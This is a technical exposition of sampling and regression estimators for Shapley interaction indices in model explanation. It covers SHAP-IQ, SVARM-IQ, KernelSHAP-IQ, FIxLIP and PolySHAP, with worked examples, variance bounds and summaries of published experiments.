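Permutation sampling uses each model output for only a few groups of features. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses each output for all of them. Thies and colleagues call this "maximum sample reuse" and trace it to 2023 work by Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia on single-player Banzhaf values.

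The method starts by rewriting the interaction index as a single sum over all masks. Any mask T splits in exactly one way into members of the group S and a context outside S, so its output appears in exactly one of the group's discrete derivatives. If T has t features, r of them in S, then

score of S = Σ (ν(T) − ν(∅)) × w(t, r)

w(t, r) = (−1)^(s − r) × (index weight of a context with t − r features)

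The weight depends only on the size of the mask and its overlap with the group, so for pairs among 20 features, a table of at most 63 numbers covers every combination of mask and pair.

Subtracting ν(∅) does not change the exact score, because the weights of all the masks add up to zero. The weights in a sample rarely do, so ν(∅) adds noise to the estimate unless it is subtracted. If a model outputs 5 on a fully masked text and its other outputs differ from that by only 0.1, this noise would hide the interactions.

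SHAP-IQ then draws masks at random, with probability p(T) for mask T, and averages

(ν(T) − ν(∅)) × w(t, r) / p(T)

over the draws. Dividing by p(T) corrects for drawing some masks more often than others. Because ν(T) is the same for every group, one model call gives a new term for every score, and the rest is multiplication. An analyst who cares about only a few groups can calculate just those.

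### One update by hand

In the three-feature game, suppose SHAP-IQ evaluates the empty and full masks exactly and samples the other six uniformly. For a pair, both possible contexts have an SII weight of 1/2, so every mask has a weight of +1/2 or −1/2. The sign is positive if the mask contains both members or neither, and negative if it contains only one. The full mask adds 2.1 × 1/2 = 1.05 to each pair's score.

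Suppose the first draw is the mask {1,2}, and its output is 1. Dividing that output by the mask's probability of 1/6 gives 6. The pair {1,2} is entirely inside the mask, so its term is 6 × 1/2 = 3. The pairs {1,3} and {2,3} each have one member inside, so each has a term of −3. The same call gives terms of 1, 1 and −2 for the three single features and −6 for the triple.

| Mask drawn | ν | Term for {1,2} | Term for {1,3} | Term for {2,3} |
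|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| {1,3} | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| {2,3} | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Average plus 1.05 | | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row gives the exact SII scores, so the method is right on average, but an estimate from a single draw can be far off. Drawing {1,2}, for example, gives an estimate of 1.05 + 3 = 4.05 for that pair, about three times the true score.

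### Enumerating the smallest and largest masks

Small and large masks are few and have large weights, so running all of them is better than sampling them. The budget determines how many SHAP-IQ runs this way. By default, it draws a mask of size t with probability proportional to 1/(t(n − t)), which favours the smallest and largest masks. With 20 features, masks with one feature make up 14.8% of the draws, and masks with ten features make up 2.8%.

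Starting with the extreme sizes, the algorithm calculates how many times, on average, it would draw each mask with the remaining budget. If that number is more than one, it runs every mask of that size and of the complementary size exactly once. With a budget of 10,000 calls, it would draw each one-feature mask about 74 times, each two-feature mask 5.8 times and each three-feature mask 0.85 times. It therefore runs all 422 masks with at most two features present or at most two missing, and uses the other 9,578 calls on random masks of the sizes in between. The 422 masks are only 0.04% of the total but account for 21% of the absolute weight in a pair's SII.

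With the same budget, permutation sampling covers about 263 orderings, which gives each pair 26 samples on average. SHAP-IQ gives each pair 9,578 samples, but they are noisier because each comes from a single output instead of a complete discrete derivative.

### What the guarantees cover

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the SHAP-IQ estimates are unbiased and consistent: they are correct on average and approach the exact scores as the number of sampled masks m grows. Chebyshev's inequality also limits the probability of a large error:

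P(error > ε) ≤ σ²/(mε²)

Here σ² is the variance of a single sampled term. For the pair {1,2} in the example, σ² is about 2.56. To keep the error below 0.1 with 95% probability, the bound requires 5,125 draws, even though the game has only eight masks. The bound is conservative because it holds for any distribution, and the normal approximation gives about 980 draws. The bound also covers only one score at a time. Extending the guarantee to all 190 pairs among 20 features at once by adding up the failure probabilities takes 190 times as many draws, if the pairs have similar variances.

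Nobody knows σ² in advance, because calculating it requires all 2^n outputs. SHAP-IQ estimates σ² from the terms it has already drawn, which gives a rough error bar for each score. That error bar can be much too small if the sample has missed a few masks with very large terms.

Thies and colleagues later derived an exact formula for the variance. It adds up the squared outputs of all the masks, each multiplied by its squared weight and divided by its sampling probability, and subtracts the squared score. Large outputs can therefore increase the variance even when the interactions are small.

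In the purely additive model that adds 0.7 for each of three features, all interactions are zero. Permutation sampling finds this with the first sample for each pair, because the discrete derivative is zero in every context. A single SHAP-IQ term for a pair has a standard deviation of 3.15, and after 1,000 draws the estimate is still typically off by about 0.1. This error remains because SHAP-IQ cancels the main effects only on average over many draws, whereas each discrete derivative cancels them exactly.

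Thies and colleagues describe SHAP-IQ as efficient to compute but inaccurate for this reason. Its variance can also grow with interaction order. They still use it to correct another estimator's errors, where the outputs it works with are small.

### The link to KernelSHAP

For single features, SHAP-IQ is a simpler form of Unbiased KernelSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP that Ian Covert and Su-In Lee proposed in 2021. KernelSHAP, the standard estimator in the SHAP software for black-box models, obtains Shapley values from a weighted linear regression on sampled masks. The regression uses a matrix of how often features appear together in those masks. This matrix doesn't depend on the model, so Unbiased KernelSHAP computes it exactly and uses the sample only for the part that involves the model's outputs.

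Fumagalli and colleagues prove that SHAP-IQ gives the same estimates from the same masks, if it uses the default sampling probabilities and enumerates only the empty and full masks. The inverse of the matrix contains only two different numbers, so the whole regression reduces to an average. The Shapley value of feature i is estimated as

(ν(all) − ν(∅))/n + (2h/m) × Σ (ν(T) − ν(∅)) × (1 if i is in T, otherwise 0, minus t/n)

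where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) and the sum runs over the m sampled masks. In the three-feature game, h is 1.5. The draw {1,2} gives features 1 and 2 a term of 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 each, and feature 3 a term of 3 × (0 − 2/3) = −2, as before.

### Which totals stay exact

The three terms 1, 1 and −2 add up to zero. This happens with every sampled mask, so the estimated Shapley values always add up to the prediction minus the baseline, however inaccurate each one is.

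The same can hold for groups. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for both the SII and the Shapley–Taylor index, a mask's weights over all groups of size k add up to zero if the mask has at least k features present and at least k missing. Such a mask moves the individual scores but not their total. If SHAP-IQ enumerates all the smaller and larger masks, the total is exact from the start. For pairs, the SII total is

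(n/2) × (ν(all) + ν(∅)) − (1/2) × Σ (ν({i}) + ν(all except i))

In the three-feature game, this is 1.5 × 2.1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.9, which equals 1.3 + 0.3 + 0.3. With 20 features, it takes only 42 masks.

As a result, Shapley–Taylor scores and k-Shapley values estimated with SHAP-IQ still add up to the prediction. Fumagalli and colleagues found numerically that Faith-Shap scores estimated this way do not, but they did not explain why. SHAP-IQ can estimate Faith-Shap scores only for groups of the highest order, because no simple formula expresses the lower-order scores as averages of discrete derivatives.

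### The 2023 experiments

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 inputs to each of two neural networks and on 50 random instances of an artificial game, with budgets of up to 16,384 model calls.

| Test | n | Value function | Source of exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 14 | Sentiment from −1 to 1, with removed tokens masked | All 16,384 masks |
| Photographs, ResNet18 | 14 | Prediction for one class, with removed regions replaced by a mean value | All 16,384 masks |
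| Artificial game | 30 | Sum of 50 random AND terms | Formula |

On the reviews and photographs, SHAP-IQ estimated the SII with a lower mean squared error than permutation sampling and was better at finding the ten strongest interactions. It also clearly outperformed permutation sampling for the Shapley–Taylor index on the reviews. The paper shows these errors only in plots.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because 14 features have only 16,384 masks. At the largest budget, exact computation was possible, and SHAP-IQ's rule enumerates every mask except those with exactly seven features. Part of its advantage at high budgets therefore comes from enumeration rather than sample reuse. The version of permutation sampling in the paper's pseudocode uses 352 model calls per ordering to estimate groups of up to four, without reusing any outputs. The largest budget would cover 46 orderings,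 in which about 60% of the groups of four never appear consecutively and therefore receive no samples.

Random sampling sometimes made SHAP-IQ's explanations less accurate. When Fumagalli and colleagues combined the SII scores up to order 4 into k-Shapley values, which magnifies the noise, they got more accurate results from the enumerated masks alone. In the three-feature game, the enumerated part gives 1.05 for the pair {1,2}, which is 0.25 too low. The typical sampling error falls to that size after about 41 random draws. For the other two pairs, the enumerated part is off by 0.75, and the typical sampling error is that small after four draws.

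For Faith-Shap on the film reviews, SHAP-IQ was less accurate than weighted regression, which also uses every model output to estimate all the scores. On the artificial game, SHAP-IQ estimated pairwise scores more accurately than regression or permutation sampling. This game is unusual because its AND terms contain 15 features on average, so a regression on single features and pairs cannot represent them. Fumagalli and colleagues concluded that no estimator was best in every setting.

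They also applied the method to a longer review that includes the lines "But it's not bad. If you like Hannibal, you'll love this." The review's 23 tokens can be masked in about 8.4 million ways. SHAP-IQ gave strongly positive scores to the pair "not" and "bad" and to the group "'ll", "love" and "this".

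## Stratified sampling with SVARM-IQ and the growth of variance with order

The noise in SHAP-IQ's estimates comes from large outputs that cancel only on average. Stratified sampling reduces this noise by dividing the masks into strata, which are sets with similar outputs, estimating each stratum's average output separately, and combining the averages. This removes the error caused by differences between strata, leaving only the error from variation within each stratum.

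### An example with four features

Suppose a model adds 2 for each of features 1, 2 and 3, adds 3 for feature 4, and adds another 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present, so the SII of the pair {1,2} is 1. An analyst has already run the model on all the masks with zero, one, three or four features, and can make four more calls on the six masks with two features.

| Mask | Output | Members of {1,2} present | SHAP-IQ term for {1,2} |
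|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 5 | both | 10 |
| {1,3} | 4 | only 1 | −4 |
| {1,4} | 5 | only 1 | −5 |
| {2,3} | 4 | only 2 | −4 |
| {2,4} | 5 | only 2 | −5 |
| {3,4} | 5 | neither | 10 |

SHAP-IQ averages the last column over four random draws. The correct average is 0.33, but the terms range from −5 to 10, so the typical error (the standard deviation) is 3.4.

A stratified method instead takes one mask from each of the four strata in the third column. The "both" and "neither" strata each contain only one mask, so they cause no error. In the other two strata, the output is either 4 or 5. The estimated SII is 0.67, 1 or 1.33, with a typical error of 0.24.

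### How SVARM-IQ assigns masks to strata

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) proposed stratified sampling for Shapley values, and *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) combined it with sample reuse. The later method splits each marginal contribution into its two outputs and averages them separately, so one model call updates the estimates for all features. Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues extended this method to groups of any size in *SVARM-IQ* (2024).

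For a given group, all the masks in a stratum contain the same members of the group and the same number of other features. A pair has four possible overlaps with a mask (both members, only i, only j, or neither) and n − 1 possible context sizes. Its SII is

1/(n − 1) × Σ (M_both(t) − M_i(t) − M_j(t) + M_neither(t)), summed over t from 0 to n − 2

where each M(t) is the average output of the stratum whose masks contain t other features. For larger groups, the signs are those of the discrete derivative.

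Each mask belongs to exactly one stratum for every group. The table shows what happens when SVARM-IQ draws {1,3} in the example.

| Pair | Members in the mask | Other features in the mask | Sign of the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | − |
| {1,3} | 1 and 3 | 0 | + |
| {1,4} | 1 | 1 | − |
| {2,3} | 3 | 1 | − |
| {2,4} | none | 2 | + |
| {3,4} | 3 | 1 | − |

The output, 4, updates one average for each of the six pairs. These averages don't depend on the interaction index, so an analyst can combine them into SII, Banzhaf or Shapley–Taylor scores without more model calls.

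By default, SVARM-IQ chooses a mask size uniformly at random, then a random mask of that size. Like SHAP-IQ, it first enumerates the smallest and largest masks. With 20 features and 10,000 calls, these are the same 422 masks as before.

### Empty and thin strata

The total number of strata for groups of k features is 2^k × C(n, k) × (n − k + 1).

| Group size | Strata per group, n = 20 | Total, n = 20 | Strata per group, n = 100 | Total, n = 100 |
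|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 14,440 | 396 | 1,960,200 |
| 3 | 144 | 164,160 | 784 | 126,772,800 |
| 4 | 272 | 1,317,840 | 1,552 | 6.1 billion |
| 5 | 512 | 7,938,048 | 3,072 | 231 billion |

Each call updates 190 of the 14,440 strata for pairs among 20 features, so sampling them all can take fewer than 14,440 calls. The samples are spread unevenly, though. With a budget of 10,000 calls, a typical stratum for masks of size 10 receives about 150 samples, while the least-sampled strata, such as the one with both members of the pair and one other feature, receive about 10.

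For a triple, the stratum with only its three members present contains just one of the 1,140 three-feature masks. At the same budget, SVARM-IQ does not sample this mask for 57% of triples.

In the basic algorithm, the average of an empty stratum stays at its starting value of zero, which can bias the scores. Suppose a model with 20 features always outputs 5, so every interaction is zero. With a budget of 500 calls, each pair has about five empty strata out of 76. Most of these have a plus sign in the score, because the rarest masks are small ones that contain both members and large ones that contain neither, so the estimated scores are about 1.1 too low on average. Subtracting ν(∅) from every output first would fix this for a constant model, but not for a model whose output rises with the number of features present.

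Memory is another limit. With 100 features, the averages and sample counts for all triples take about 2 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, and those for all groups of five take 3.7 terabytes. Kolpaczki and colleagues suggest using coarser strata or estimating fewer groups.

### What SVARM-IQ guarantees

For their proofs, Kolpaczki and colleagues add a warm-up that draws one mask for every stratum not computed exactly. They also assume at least four features and a budget large enough for the enumeration, the warm-up and at least one more draw. They assume nothing about the model itself. Kolpaczki (2025) explains in *Approximating the Shapley Value and Shapley Interactions* that this was deliberate, because structural assumptions would limit where the methods apply and weaken their guarantees.

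Under these conditions, the estimates are unbiased. If R random draws remain after the warm-up, the variance of an SII estimate is at most

- (2/R) × the sum of the variances of the group's sampled strata, for pairs
- (n^(k − 1)/R) × the same sum, for groups of k ≥ 3 features

The bound for pairs is tighter because its proof uses a distribution of mask sizes that gives the rarest strata more samples. By Chebyshev's inequality, dividing either bound by ε² gives an upper bound on the probability of an error larger than ε. These bounds are non-asymptotic, so they hold for a finite number of draws.

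The warm-up takes many calls because it doesn't reuse samples. With 20 features, the enumeration and warm-up take 12,582 calls for pairs and 112,712 for triples. With 100 features, they take about 2.2 million calls for pairs.

Suppose the outputs within each stratum have a standard deviation of 0.1. For a pair among 20 features, the bound requires 8,320 further draws to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% probability, or about 21,000 calls in total. For a triple, it requires about 2.8 million draws, which is more than the total number of masks (1,048,576). The bound for triples is therefore not useful at this size, but the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

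A second bound uses the range of outputs in each stratum instead of their variance, and it falls exponentially as R grows. But for pairs among 20 features, it too drops below 100% only when there are more draws than masks.

### The 2024 experiments

Kolpaczki and colleagues compared SVARM-IQ with SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling, using exact scores as the reference.

| Test | n | Runs | Removed features |
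|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 14 | 50 | Deleted from the text |
| Photographs, vision transformer | 9 and 16 | 20 and 30 | Replaced by an empty token |
| Photographs, ResNet18 | 14 | 50 | Painted grey |
| Artificial sum of 50 AND terms | 20 | 50 | Not needed |

On the film reviews and the vision transformer, SVARM-IQ had the lowest mean squared error for the SII of pairs and triples and was the best at finding the ten strongest interactions. Its advantage appeared already at small budgets. On ResNet18, it estimated Shapley–Taylor scores more accurately than both alternatives. The paper gives these errors only as curves.

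For Faith-Shap on ResNet18, weighted regression was more accurate than SVARM-IQ. Kolpaczki and colleagues left open whether regression could do as well for the SII.

They also explained one photograph of two Labradors, divided into 16 patches, with 5,000 calls instead of the 65,536 needed for exact scores. The SVARM-IQ scores looked almost identical to the exact ones. Patches showing eyes had negative interactions with each other, since one pair of eyes is nearly enough for the model to recognise a dog, while eyes and mouth had a positive interaction. Permutation sampling's estimates of the strength and sign of some interactions were badly wrong, which is unsurprising because 5,000 calls give each pair at most about 21 samples.

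Enumeration explains little of SVARM-IQ's accuracy in this example, since only 274 of the 5,000 calls evaluated masks of the smallest and largest sizes. However, none of the experiments had more than 20 features. Fumagalli and colleagues called SVARM-IQ the most powerful estimator of the SII when they introduced KernelSHAP-IQ later in 2024, but they cited only these experiments.

### How the variance grows with order

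In May 2026, Thies and colleagues proved how quickly the variance of sample reuse without strata can grow. Their theorem assumes independent draws in which every mask size is equally likely. If no output exceeds V in absolute value, the variance of an SII estimate after m draws is at most a constant times

- V² × log(n)/m for single features
- V² × n^(k − 1)/m for groups of k ≥ 2 features

The constant depends only on k. The proof also gives an exact factor G for which the variance is at most G × V²/m. The table shows G and the number of draws needed for a typical error of 0.05 in the worst case, with V = 1.

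| Group size | G, n = 20 | G, n = 100 | Draws, n = 20 | Draws, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| 2 | 58 | 223 | 23,000 | 89,000 |
| 3 | 395 | 5,770 | 158,000 | 2.3 million |

Going from 20 to 100 features multiplies the required draws by 1.4 for single features, 3.9 for pairs and 14.6 for triples.

Thies and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a better proof could not remove the growth. In their example, the model outputs 1 on every mask, so all interactions are zero, but the variance of the estimates is exactly G/m. SHAP-IQ avoids this case by subtracting ν(∅), but the subtraction has no effect if the model outputs 0 on the empty mask and 1 on all others. For pairs among 20 features, G is then 57.6, compared with 57.7 in the original example.

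Evaluating the smallest and largest masks exactly helps more. When the 422 masks from the earlier example are evaluated this way, the factor for the remaining draws is about 20 for pairs and 221 for triples.

### Where the growth comes from

Much of the variance comes from two masks, one containing only the group and the other containing everything except the group. For a triple among 20 features, the SII gives each a weight of 1/18. The sampler draws a mask of size 3 once in 21 draws, and only one in 1,140 of those is the right triple, so it draws the triple's own mask about once in 24,000 draws. To compensate, the estimator multiplies the output by 1,330. Together, the two masks account for 37% of G.

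With 100 features, there are 161,700 triples, the multiplier is 166,650, and the two masks account for 59% of G. The number of groups grows as n^k while the SII weight of these masks shrinks only as 1/n, which gives the growth rate of n^(k − 1).

A sampler designed for a single triple could avoid this growth by drawing each mask in proportion to its weight for that triple. Thies and colleagues show that the factor is then 4^k, or 64 for triples, regardless of n. But those draws would suit only that triple, so with 20 features the analyst would need 1,140 samples, one for each triple, to replace one shared sample whose factor is about six times larger. The growth therefore comes from reusing one sample for every triple, but reuse still takes far fewer draws when the analyst wants every score.

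The Banzhaf index avoids this trade-off because it gives all masks the same weight for every group. Drawing all masks with equal probability therefore suits all groups at once and gives a factor of 4^k. If the sampler instead makes all mask sizes equally likely, the factor grows as 4^k × √n. For triples, it is 169 with 20 features and 364 with 100.

### Whether stratification avoids the growth

For the constant model, every stratum has zero variance, so SVARM-IQ estimates every interaction as exactly zero once each stratum contains a sample. The lower bound therefore does not apply to stratified sampling.

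For most models, however, the variance still grows with order. Once every stratum contains many samples, the variance of a stratified estimate is approximately a sum over strata, in which each stratum contributes its variance times its squared weight, divided by its number of samples. If all strata had the same variance σ², this sum would be G × σ²/m, with the same G as before. Strata with a single mask have no variance, which lowers the factor.

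| Group size | Without strata, n = 20 | With strata, n = 20 | Without strata, n = 100 | With strata, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 | 31 | 223 | 117 |
| 3 | 395 | 166 | 5,770 | 2,051 |

The factors with strata are two to three times smaller but grow at the same rate, because masks that contain the whole group and one other feature are almost as rare as the group alone. The larger benefit comes from multiplying these factors by σ² instead of V². If outputs reach 1 but vary by only 0.1 within a stratum, this alone reduces the variance bound by a factor of 100.

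The benefit disappears when mask size and overlap barely predict the output. Suppose a single word determines the sentiment of a 20-word review, and the output is 1 with that word and 0 without it. For a pair of other words, the output has a variance of 0.247 in the stratum of masks that contain both members and eight other words, compared with 0.25 over all masks.

Thies and colleagues found no systematic difference between SVARM-IQ and SHAP-IQ when they used each to correct a proxy model's errors on five games at order 2. A likely reason is that the proxy had already captured how the output changes with the number of features present, so stratification had little variance left to remove.

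## Estimating interactions by weighted regression, 2022 to 2026

SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ estimate an interaction by averaging model outputs, so the features' separate effects cancel only approximately. Regression fits the separate effects and the interactions together. If the model is purely additive, every estimated interaction is exactly zero once there are enough masks to determine the regression coefficients.

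### Shapley values as the solution of a regression

The idea goes back to KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, using a result that Abraham Charnes and colleagues had published in 1988. Give each feature one number φ_i, and predict the output for a mask by adding up the numbers of the features present:

ν(T) ≈ ν(∅) + Σ φ_i, summed over the features i in T

The prediction must be exact on the full mask. On a mask with t features, the squared error has weight 1/C(n − 2, t − 1). The φ's that minimize the total weighted error over all masks are the Shapley values.

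In the three-feature game, the six masks with one or two features all have weight 1, and the best fit gives each feature a coefficient of 0.7. This additive formula fits the model poorly, predicting 1.4 for {1,3}, where the output is 0.5. The coefficients still equal the Shapley values exactly, no matter how poor the fit is.

KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of masks and solves the regression on that sample. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), every output helps estimate all n values, and the estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows.

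### One coefficient per group

Weighted regression can estimate interactions by using a coefficient for every group of up to k features. Each coefficient is included in the sum only when the whole group is present. With KernelSHAP's weights, the exact solution is Faith-Shap. With equal weights on all masks, the coefficients for groups of k features are their Banzhaf interaction indices.

Tsai and colleagues compared this regression with permutation sampling for two other indices. They counted the model calls needed to bring the mean squared error of the pair scores below 0.001.

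| Index and estimator | Film reviews, BERT, n = 15 | Bank marketing, XGBoost, n = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley–Taylor, permutation sampling | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII, permutation sampling | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Exact computation takes 32,768 calls for the reviews and 131,072 for the bank data. The rows differ in both index and estimator, so the table does not isolate the benefit of regression.

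### A regression for the SII

The same regression does not give the SII. For the job with eleven people, it gives each pair −0.091, while each pair's SII is 0. No regression for the SII was known until 2024, when Fumagalli and colleagues found one that fits one order at a time and used it in KernelSHAP-IQ.

They first fit the Shapley values, subtract the predictions from the outputs, and then fit the pair interactions to what is left. In the order-2 k-Shapley values, a pair's SII counts in full when both members are present, but each member's own score falls by half of it. The pair's net effect is therefore zero on masks with both members or neither, and minus half the SII on masks with exactly one.

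The three-feature game shows the second step. The last column lists the pairs that have exactly one member in each mask.

| Masks | Left over after the Shapley values | Average | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2,3} | −0.7 and −0.9 | −0.8 | {1,2} and {1,3} |
| {2} and {1,3} | −0.7 and −0.9 | −0.8 | {1,2} and {2,3} |
| {3} and {1,2} | −0.2 and −0.4 | −0.3 | {1,3} and {2,3} |

The best fit matches each average, so the SIIs of the two pairs in each row must add up to 1.6, 1.6 and 0.6. The only solution is 1.3, 0.3 and 0.3, as before.

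With more features, the result depends on the weights. Masks with at least two features present and at least two missing have weight 1/C(n − 4, t − 2), where t is the number of features present. The weights of all other masks tend to infinity. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that regression with these weights gives the pairwise SII for any n ≥ 4.

For larger groups they have only a conjecture, which they checked numerically. It uses analogous weights, but masks with fewer than k features present or missing enter through their SII weights instead of the regression. No proof seems to have been published since. Other work settled a different conjecture, about paired sampling, in 2026.

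### The two versions of KernelSHAP-IQ

The consistent version follows these steps on a sample of masks, after enumerating the smallest and largest ones. Its pair scores converge to the SII. However, errors in the Shapley values carry over into the pair scores, and errors in the pair scores carry over into the triple scores.

The inconsistent version fits all orders in one regression with KernelSHAP's weights. At order 2, this is the Faith-Shap regression written in different coefficients, so its pair scores converge to Faith-Shap's instead of the SII. For the eleven-person job, more masks would bring the pair score closer to −0.091.

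Fumagalli and colleagues tested both versions on models with 8 to 16 features and on artificial games with 20 and 40 features, and published the errors only as curves. Both versions were clearly more accurate than permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ on house prices (8 features) and bike rentals (12 features). On film reviews with 14 words, the consistent version was as accurate as SVARM-IQ for pairs and more accurate for triples. The inconsistent version did well at small budgets, especially on the artificial games with 20 features.

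The clearest advantages are on the smallest problems. Eight features have 256 masks and twelve have 4,096, so an analyst could compute those scores exactly.

### The cost of the regression

A regression with p unknowns and m masks takes about m·p² operations. Since p grows as n^k, this is often written as m·n^(2k). The table uses 100 features and twice as many masks as unknowns.

| Order | Unknowns | Memory for a p × p matrix | Operations |
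|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 kB | 2 × 10^6 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 204 MB | 2.6 × 10^11 |
| 3 | 166,750 | 222 GB | 9.3 × 10^15 |

For a language model that needs 32 trillion operations per call, even the order-3 regression takes less computation than 300 calls. The obstacles are instead the 333,500 calls and the memory. For a small model that runs in microseconds, the regression can take most of the time.

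### When there are fewer masks than unknowns

With too few masks, many sets of scores fit the outputs perfectly. Suppose an analyst has run the three-feature game on only the empty mask, the three single features and the full mask. The single features must score 0, 0 and 0.5, and the three pairs must add up to 1.6, but the data don't determine how to divide the 1.6 among them.

An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute scores to the error, which favours solutions with many zeros. If few scores are non-zero and the masks are random, the number of masks needed grows roughly with the number of non-zero scores times the logarithm of the number of unknowns. For 50 non-zero scores among 5,050, several hundred masks may be enough. Tsai and colleagues use an L1 penalty, but they have 887 masks for 120 unknowns, so their results don't show how well it works with fewer masks than unknowns.

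The penalty cannot help choose between candidates that the masks fail to distinguish. In the example, the penalty is the same whether all of the 1.6 goes to {1,2}, all of it goes to {1,3} or it is split three ways, because the absolute scores add up to 1.6 each time.

It also has trouble separating overlapping groups. Over random masks that keep each feature half the time, the columns for {1,2} and {1,2,3} have a correlation of 0.65, so the regression can easily assign one group's effect to the other. The scores may also not be sparse. A single AND term with ten members has one non-zero Möbius coefficient, but at order 2 it gives 55 non-zero Faith-Shap scores. Raising k to include the term itself brings back the problem of too many columns, since every candidate group needs its own column.

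### Fitting all the Möbius coefficients at once

*Unlocking the Game* (Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije, 2025) avoids building the columns. Its method, GEM-FIX, fits the Möbius coefficients of all 2^n − 1 non-empty groups with an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution needs only one number α per sampled mask, and a group's coefficient is the sum of the α's of the masks that contain it. Finding the α's for m sampled masks means solving m equations in m unknowns. The matrix entry for two masks that share r features is 2^r − 1, the number of non-empty groups inside both.

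The L2 penalty spreads effects over many groups. In the three-feature game, if the only sampled mask is the full one, with output 2.1, each of the seven groups gets a coefficient of 0.3, while the true coefficients are 0.5, 1, 0.6 and four zeros. To find the important interactions, Mohammadi and colleagues add an L1 penalty on the α's. This leaves few masks with nonzero α's but possibly many groups with nonzero coefficients, since one mask with ten features contributes to 1,023 groups.

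They tested detection on 120 artificial datasets, each with two interactions of orders 2, 3 and 4.

| Order | True interactions | Found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 236 | 43 |
| 3 | 240 | 228 | 32 |
| 4 | 240 | 160 | 19 |

Many of the false pairs came from overlapping terms. When a dataset contained both {1,2} and {1,2,3}, for example, the method also reported {1,3} and {2,3}.

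### Images and captions

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies regression to CLIP and similar models, which score how well a caption matches an image. The features are the image patches and the words or word pieces of the caption. The paper's method, FIxLIP, keeps each feature with probability p and fits a term for each feature and each pair. At p = 0.5 this gives Banzhaf scores. A larger p keeps more of the input, so the model receives fewer unrecognizable images.

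FIxLIP decides independently whether to keep each feature, so it can draw image masks and caption masks separately. CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately and compares them only at the end. As a result, 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked captions need only 3,072 encoder runs to produce 2,097,152 similarity scores, one for each pair. Baniecki and colleagues measured a speed-up of more than 20 times for the model runs and about 5 times for the whole explanation. It is unknown whether the Shapley weights can be separated in the same way.

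An image of 196 patches with a caption of 30 tokens has 25,425 pairs of features. FIxLIP can reduce this number by keeping only the 72 features with the largest individual scores, which form 2,556 pairs, or by keeping only the 5,880 pairs that link a patch to a token. The first option can miss a feature that matters only through interactions.

One test combined four pictures into one image and measured how much of the interaction strength correctly linked each word to its own picture. FIxLIP scored 0.85 with p = 0.7, compared with 0.37 for Shapley values. The test favours pair scores because a single score per word cannot link that word to a particular part of the image. FIxLIP became less faithful as the number of patches grew, and it does not estimate interactions beyond pairs. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) uses the same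 regression for a biomedical model.

### Fitting interactions to improve single-feature scores

Interactions can also be useful when the analyst only wants Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) fits interactions and then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. In the three-feature game, the order-2 fit gives feature 1 a coefficient of −0.1 and its two pairs coefficients of 1.3 and 0.3, so feature 1's Shapley value is −0.1 + (1.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.7.

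The result is provably exact if the regression uses all masks and includes every individual feature, regardless of which groups it includes. This also explains why the inconsistent version of KernelSHAP-IQ converged to the correct Shapley values in its experiments. An analyst can therefore include only half of the triples if including all of them would take too much computation.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 models with 8 to 101 features, using up to 20,000 masks. Including higher-order interactions gave more accurate Shapley values when there were enough masks to fit them. With 60 or more features, they could fit few triples within the mask budget, and the gains were modest.

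### Why running complements helps

The order-2 fit turned out to have an equivalent that needs much less computation. In paired sampling, the analyst runs each mask together with its complement, which keeps exactly the features the mask removes. *shapr* (2025) credits Ian Covert and Su-In Lee in 2021, among others, with using paired sampling in KernelSHAP, and describes the reduction in variance as significant.

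In the three-feature game without its three-way term, the full output is 1.5 and each Shapley value is 0.5. The mask {1} has an output of 0, which gives an estimate of 0 for feature 1. Its complement {2,3} has an output of 0.5, which gives an estimate of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The average of the two estimates is 0.5, the exact value, because the first omits the interaction of 1 between features 1 and 2, the second counts all of it, and feature 1's correct share is half.

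Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that paired KernelSHAP is exact whenever the model has no interactions above order 2 and the masks determine the coefficients. *PolySHAP* shows more generally that, for any model, paired KernelSHAP gives the same Shapley values as a paired order-2 fit, if there are enough masks for the order-2 fit. With 100 features, this avoids fitting coefficients for 4,950 pairs.

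*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a mask is replaced by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same.

| Masks | Outputs | Odd half | Even half |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} and none | 2.1 and 0 | 1.05 and −1.05 | 1.05 |
| {1,2} and {3} | 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.75 |
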